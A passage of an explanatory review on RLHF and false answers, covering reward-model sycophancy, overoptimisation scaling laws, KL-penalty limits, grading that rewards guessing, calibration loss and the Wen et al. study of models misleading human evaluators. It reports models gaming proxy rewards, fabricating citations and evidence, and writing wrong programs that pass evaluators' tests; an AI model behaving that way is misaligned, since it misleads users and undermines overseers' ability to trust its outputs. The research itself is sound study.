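To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used questions from a public sycophancy test built mainly on general-knowledge benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure of it. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

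On most prompts, the three reward models gave a higher average reward to correcting the user than to agreeing. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a share that was similar for all the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers got enough of each kind of response to compare by instructing the model to produce them, but the gap may therefore reflect more than agreement. A model told to be supportive may write in a warmer or more assertive style, and reward models can score some styles higher than others. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The prompts are also uneven. One published example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false claim to correct.

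Next they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As $N$ grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less common on those where it favoured correction. Part of this result is expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers. But they measured the gap on another model's responses to explicit instructions, and it still predicted how selection would change this model's ordinary answers.

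A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison doesn't vary the reward. The result is also a little surprising, since most prompts had a gap in favour of correction. It is consistent with the theory, in which the size of each gap and the model's starting uncertainty matter as well as the number of prompts on each side, but the experiment doesn't show that those two factors explain the rise.

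Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. Ordinary training reaches it if the reward for agreeing with a false belief is reduced by

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

For a falsehood with a constant one-point lead, $\lambda$ is exactly one point, which lowers the falsehood's share to its starting value of 10% but no further. The researchers did not train a model with this correction, so its effect on sycophancy and the model's other behaviour is still a prediction. The correction also requires a program that can detect agreement and identify which prompts contain false beliefs. Training could exploit that program's mistakes just as it exploits the reward model's.

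### How far the score can be trusted

The error in the reward is known in these examples, but in practice nobody can measure the true reward of an arbitrary response, which makes it hard to see when optimisation has gone too far. To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 of which were used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

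The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score $R$ followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than it was at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and declines more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

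Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. Proxies withstood optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more data, although they learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy.

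Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers past the point where it helps. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy indicated. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of any gain would be real.

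These curves cover only part of the problem of convincing falsehoods, because they measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't capture answers that exploit the labellers' own mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO also overoptimise. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, the formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, both fitted well, so this evidence doesn't favour either formula. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

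Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The argument assumes that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can then raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of those is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

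Under this rule, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80%. The study used no human preferences and reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy. The rule also doesn't predict how steeply the gold score falls after the peak.

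### When a KL penalty protects

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. For a policy that had moved a given distance, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Early stopping is still useful, but a developer has to know where to stop and can't tell from the proxy score.

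Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to its starting point. They model the proxy reward as true value plus error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Then some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

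Suppose the starting policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that a score above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A new policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15. A policy that produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts achieves the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the extreme scores are all error, the true value hardly changes. If the starting policy's scores instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

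Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper bound. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes random errors on mediocre ones, and its errors average zero at every level of quality. Under extreme optimisation, the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average true value falls back to where it started.

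Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normal, but the scores of random strings were less clear for one of the models. A search for adversarial strings found none that would make the strategy of gaining high reward with little KL divergence work. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. They therefore suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues observed comes from errors that depend on true value, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Even where heavy tails exist, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

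The KL penalty can fail to prevent an ordinary falsehood even when the error in the reward has no heavy tail. Raising a response from 10% to 69% of the output on a prompt produces a KL divergence of about 1.0, and making it the only response produces 2.3. For comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling produces about 5.9. Raising a response from one in a million to 69% would produce about 9. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish that the starting model would almost never write, but poorly against mistakes it already makes one time in ten.

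## Why models answer when they do not know

Optimisation can make a falsehood that the starting model sometimes produces more frequent, but this doesn't explain where the falsehood came from. A model that lacks the right answer can either guess or answer that it doesn't know. Missing knowledge makes a guess likely to be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model guesses instead of answering that it doesn't know.

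An instruction can make a model give more false answers without changing what it has learned. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. It answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. They then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. It answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, more than tripling its false answers. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so declining had mostly avoided errors.

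### False statements from error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the theory behind the experiment. It shows that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained none. The argument links writing valid statements to the easier task of telling them from errors.

Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an error set $\mathcal{E}$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid statements, and $\hat p$ the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate is $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$, the probability that it writes something false. Now set it a quiz. Half the items come from the training distribution, the other half are errors picked at random, and the model has to mark each one as valid or not. It marks an item valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$,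 meaning that it would write that statement with more than this probability. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it marks wrongly (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta=|\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of statements the model marks valid.

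Each false statement that the model marks valid makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds more than twice as much to the error rate as to the quiz mistakes. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of statements the model marks as errors. The valid statements in $\mathcal{B}$ are quiz mistakes, and they make up $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ of the quiz. The model's probability of writing something in $\mathcal{B}$ differs from $p(\mathcal{B})$ by at most $\delta$. No statement in $\mathcal{B}$ has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so the valid ones account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, and false statements account for the rest. Adding the error rates from the false statements marked valid and those in $\mathcal{B}$ gives the bound.

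The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text, which is a kind of miscalibration. Calibration more often refers to whether a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities of everything in $\mathcal{T}$ up or down together.

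Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the text always answers such questions with a date. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore marks the true date as an error. That date makes up half of the quiz, so the model's error rate on the quiz is 1/2. The bound is $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}-0$, or 99.7%, and the model names a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

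A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. But the training text contains no such replies, so $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Later training can move a model away from the frequencies in its training text.

They also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and have to be memorised one by one. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the share of $N$ training examples that are the only mention of their fact. Facts mentioned once indicate how many others the text never mentions, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet new ones. With probability at least 99%,

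$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{k}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The paper's summary of this result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That holds only for very large $N$. With $\delta=0$ and 364 wrong dates, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

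Models also make errors about facts that aren't rare. Published articles are mentioned in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such facts less well than a database of titles would. They give a similar explanation for miscounted letters. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, correctly answered 1.

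Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucination. Their proof lists all models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second, and so on. They also show that any model answering yes or no to questions that no program can always decide, such as whether a given program will ever stop, will be wrong infinitely often. Neither argument covers a model that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and so states nothing false, though it leaves most questions unanswered.

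### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by grading models the way many exams grade students, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

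A penalty for errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points, a guess that has probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

$$q-(1-q)L$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t=L/(1+L)$. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. With no penalty, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, more than declining would earn. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 and the expected score from guessing is $0.3-0.7\times3=-1.8$.

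| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0.75 points for declining and nothing for an error. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, less than the 0.75 for declining.

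Training that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else could lead a model to state more falsehoods on new questions, even though it never scores a falsehood above an honest admission of ignorance. On any one training question, a wrong guess and an admission score the same, so at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective their relative odds don't change, and only the correct answer gains. But a model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones may learn only that answering earns more on average than declining. Suppose its guesses are right 30% of the time, so answering earns an average of 0.3 points and declining earns 0. In a simplified picture that treats answering as a single action, the optimum multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{0.3\beta}$. At $\beta=10$, a model that declined 90% of such questions would end up declining 31% of them.

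Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. But an admission of ignorance may be judged unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

To see how such scores might discourage a fix, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one on four frontier models in February 2026. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The paper prints each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate, from which the other figures follow:

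| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but all four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy. A model that often declines to answer doesn't necessarily decline the right questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and still got 45% of the rest wrong, about as many as GPT-5 and Grok 4. The questions are mostly obscure, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary use. The researchers also ran each model on its default settings without equalising cost.

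As a remedy, the researchers propose printing the scoring rule in the question. When they did, all four models scored higher under a penalty of 1 than when the penalty was hidden, so each could adjust its guessing to some extent. They did not adjust enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the consistency check and would have done better by declining every question. With the rule printed, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The comparison with no penalty needs care because the researchers changed the procedure there, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

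One objection to this account is that benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't affect what happens inside them. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 post summarising the preprint, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The reply in the 2026 paper is that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by the benchmark scores they lead to. This is a reasonable account of how companies work, but the paper doesn't test it by training two models under different grading rules. Instead, it varies the instructions given to finished models.

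Kalai and colleagues argue that better knowledge or web search would not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no findable answer and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. They are more receptive to the objection that a written scoring rule is artificial because users rarely say how serious an error would be. They also accept that "correct", "wrong" and "declined" are crude categories with no place for a hedged answer, though they note that most existing benchmarks lack even the "declined" category.

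Some researchers have applied the same idea to training rather than grading. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for calibrated confidence and cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers during training worsens calibration and increases hallucination.

### Causes that need no flawed reward

A model can also learn to state falsehoods by copying people who believe them, and a model that imitates human text better also reproduces its common mistakes better. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested models on questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. The largest models tested, from around the time of GPT-3, were generally the least truthful.

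If models give false answers because they copy them from human writing, those answers should be ones that people actually give, and they should appear before any reward is used. Both hold for popular misconceptions, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training tends to reduce this kind of error. A reward can still increase it on particular questions, as Sharma and colleagues found when a reward model preferred a persuasive defence of a misconception. Copying can't explain an invented birthday or court case, though, because nobody wrote that falsehood for the model to copy.

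John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different account in a 2023 lecture on RLHF, tracing the problem to supervised fine-tuning. If a labeller writes a confident, correct answer containing a fact that the model never learned, the model learns to state things for which it has no basis. If the labeller instead writes "I don't know" about something the model does know, the model learns to withhold knowledge. Labellers can't see what the model knows, so careful writing alone can't prevent either mistake.

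Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a possible solution. The model tries its own answers and can learn which of its internal signals accompany correct ones, provided that a confident error scores worse than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar penalty for errors. Raters' dislike of hedging could undermine this condition, because a reward model trained on their choices may score admissions of ignorance too low.

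Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the examples with new facts more slowly than those with facts it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes about other facts. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that hallucinations first fell and then rose, so stopping training early would avoid much of the harm.

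That experiment used no reward, so unfamiliar demonstrations are enough to cause false answers on their own. It doesn't show how much they contribute in a deployed chatbot. One way to find out would be to train two models, one with the unfamiliar facts removed from its demonstrations and one with them left in, and keep the later stages the same. If demonstrations are the main cause, the first model should invent less as soon as SFT ends. If the reward is the main cause, the two models should invent about equally often after reinforcement learning.

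Fine-tuning can also distort a model's confidence without teaching it anything false. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning alone can significantly degrade calibration, so a flawed reward is not the only cause. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of different prompts more alike, which leaves it less able to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Label smoothing changes the training target so that the demonstrated word gets slightly less than 100% probability and the alternatives share the rest. It reduced calibration error in every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

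The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

### Before and after RLHF

The first comparisons across training stages had mixed results. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made things up on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, so the whole training pipeline roughly halved the rate. But their chart also shows a lower rate for models with supervised fine-tuning alone than for those that went on to RLHF. The demonstrations used in fine-tuning brought the improvement, and reinforcement learning seems to have reversed some of it. The prompts in these tasks contain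 the facts the model needs, so the results don't show what a model does when it lacks them.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plotted the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers against how often it was right. Confidence closely matched accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots.

A reward can cause this loss of calibration without favouring false answers. Suppose a base model puts 70% on answer A and 30% on answer B, and answers it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. If the reward scores A one point higher, the optimum at $\beta=3$ raises A's share to 98%. A is still the model's top answer and is just as likely to be correct as before, but the model's probability now overstates its reliability. Almost any reward that scores the likelier answer higher would have this effect. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee truthfulness.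 As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that was always wrong and always gave its answers 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Later studies used free answers instead of multiple-choice letters. A researcher can sample many answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and treat each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applied this method to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, though they were underconfident when told to reason step by step. Post-training could leave models poorly calibrated.

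*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors across the training stages of open models based on Llama and Mistral. These errors increased by a factor of up to 13.7, and the paper attributes most of the growth to direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models' probabilities also grew sharper at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning. The paper calls this sequence a causal ladder, but comparing stages can't isolate the effect of the reward.

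Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found a different pattern in some of the same models. He registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about US case law, medicine and other research to every stage of three open model series, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Almost all of the rise came between the base and SFT checkpoints, and the share stayed fairly flat after that.

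This timing fits Schulman's account better than the reward explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the demonstrations used in SFT may come from models already trained with RLHF. The low starting point is also partly an artefact, because a model can't invent a source if it doesn't cite one. Only 5.3% of the OLMo base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76.3% after the final stage.

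Naboulsi had also predicted that a reward for looking well sourced would raise fabrication most steeply on questions whose sources exist but are hard to recall. The odds of fabrication did rise about 9% more per stage on those questions than on the well-known ones, but that difference is small enough to be chance. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect he was looking for, but a larger set of 15 checkpoints also showed no such effect.

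Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When he asked for at least two academic citations, fabrication rose from 34% to 74% of responses in post-trained models but fell from 9% to under 1% in base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much weaker effect, so length wasn't the main reason. Rewarding citations without checking them would produce this pattern. In a related test, a preference model that saw only surface features of citations favoured the post-trained responses 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But as Naboulsi says, instruction-following alone could also produce the pattern. A model trained to follow instructions would give two sources when told to, even if it had to invent them, so the false answer would come from a conflict between following the instruction and being truthful.

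The measurements have their own weaknesses. A language model with web search checked most of the doubtful citations to see if they were real, and a single person reviewed its work. *The Alignment Paradox* measures a different quantity, so its results and these could both be right. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to supply an answer or a source whether it has one or not, and the later stages may make it more confident in what it supplies.

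### Belief and assertion

All of these explanations allow that a model could give a better answer than it does. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between what a model treats as likely and what it tells the user. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

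For each of many statements, let $b$ be the probability the model assigns to the statement when asked a direct multiple-choice question, and let $y$ be 1 if it asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|\mathrm{corr}(b,y)|$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of two products having some feature, and 10% to each of two others. If it tells a customer that only the first two have the feature, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for one product from each pair, the index is 1. If it claims the feature for three of the four, the index is 0.42. A model that claimed the opposite of everything it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth, and a separate count of false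 claims is needed to tell honesty from lying.

Liang and colleagues applied the index to an assistant that helps customers choose products in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, the index rose, and the assistant became much more likely to claim that a product had a desirable feature when it hadn't been given enough information to know. Missing knowledge can't explain that change, because the assistant had the same facts before and after training.

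The measure treats a multiple-choice probability as the model's belief. But that probability is another output of the same model, and RLHF distorts such probabilities, as the GPT-4 plots show. A weaker correlation could therefore come partly from a worse measure of belief. The growth in unsupported claims doesn't depend on this assumption, since anyone can compare what the assistant was told with what it told the customer.

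## Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing? The human experiment and its re-examination

RLHF could make a model's false answers harder to catch even if it didn't make them more common. Wen and colleagues tested this in the experiment that produced the invented statistics about open-access publishing. They paid people to judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF. The evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although hardly any more were correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had been given too little of each passage to answer most of the questions. When they fixed the setup, RLHF made the model much more accurate.

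### The tasks, rewards and evaluators

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

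The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems to solve in Python. Problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Training used three proxy rewards, two for reading and one for programming. The "task-specific" reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers with arguments attached. The "general" one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people check programs. Participants wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model could pass.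 The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

The starting models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. The reading model was Llama 2 fine-tuned on 531 example answers, and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 2,148 example programs. Both then went through reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm.

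For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. They could see the whole passage, but 3,800 words is too much to read carefully in that time, so they had to search for the relevant part. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which model had written an answer and never judged the same question twice. The researchers had initially hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but after a trial round they dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model blindly.

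### What changed after RLHF

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. In the table, evaluator error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

| Setup | Approval | Correctness | Evaluator error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
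| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

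These figures also show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Let $c$ be the share of all answers that are correct and approved, $w$ the share that are wrong and approved, and $C$ the share that are correct. Approval is $c+w$. Evaluator error is $w+(C-c)$, because a verdict is wrong if it approves a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. Adding the two gives $2w+C$, so the change in $w$ is

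$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta\text{approval}+\Delta\text{error}-\Delta C}{2}$$

For reading with the general reward, approved wrong answers rose by $(9.4+7.4+1.8)/2=9.3$ points, accounting for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, if correctness did not change, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved correct answers fell by about 5.

The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could change simply because RLHF changed which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of the starting model's 50 obvious errors and 60% of its 50 subtle ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. If training removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones unchanged, the rate would rise to 60%, even though no wrong answer had become more convincing.

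Counting only shared errors avoids this problem. This works better for the reading task than for the programming task. Each reading question has only one wrong option, so both models argued for the same answer and only their arguments differed, whereas two wrong programs for the same problem can be wrong in different ways.

The restriction also leaves fewer questions. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 per setup. For 200 of these, the two models were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. With that many questions, rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance, but their size is uncertain by ten points or more.

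Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. The programming result only just reached statistical significance ($p=0.049$) because there were only ten evaluators. Evaluators also put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

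### Why evaluators believed the wrong answers

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one option, with evidence that seemed to support it.

Some of the misleading evidence consisted of genuine quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly chose aliens. The starting model quoted a line that had nothing to do with robots, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model quoted passages that made the Belphins seem alien, and the evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. Checking those quotations against the story wouldn't have exposed the error.

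In programming, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One problem asks whether a clerk who starts with no money can give change to a queue of people buying 25-ruble tickets. The starting model's program looked back at earlier customers without checking that there were any, an error the evaluator easily spotted. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that error and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

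The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

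A model can make all of these changes without any information about its evaluators. A program that handles simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. Several of the changes would improve a correct answer, since arguments should be consistent and programs should handle unusual inputs. They mislead people here because the evaluators had relied mainly on obvious flaws to recognize wrong answers.

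### Training on true correctness

To check whether the proxy rewards caused the change, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing all the APPS tests. Evaluators then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the proxy rewards.

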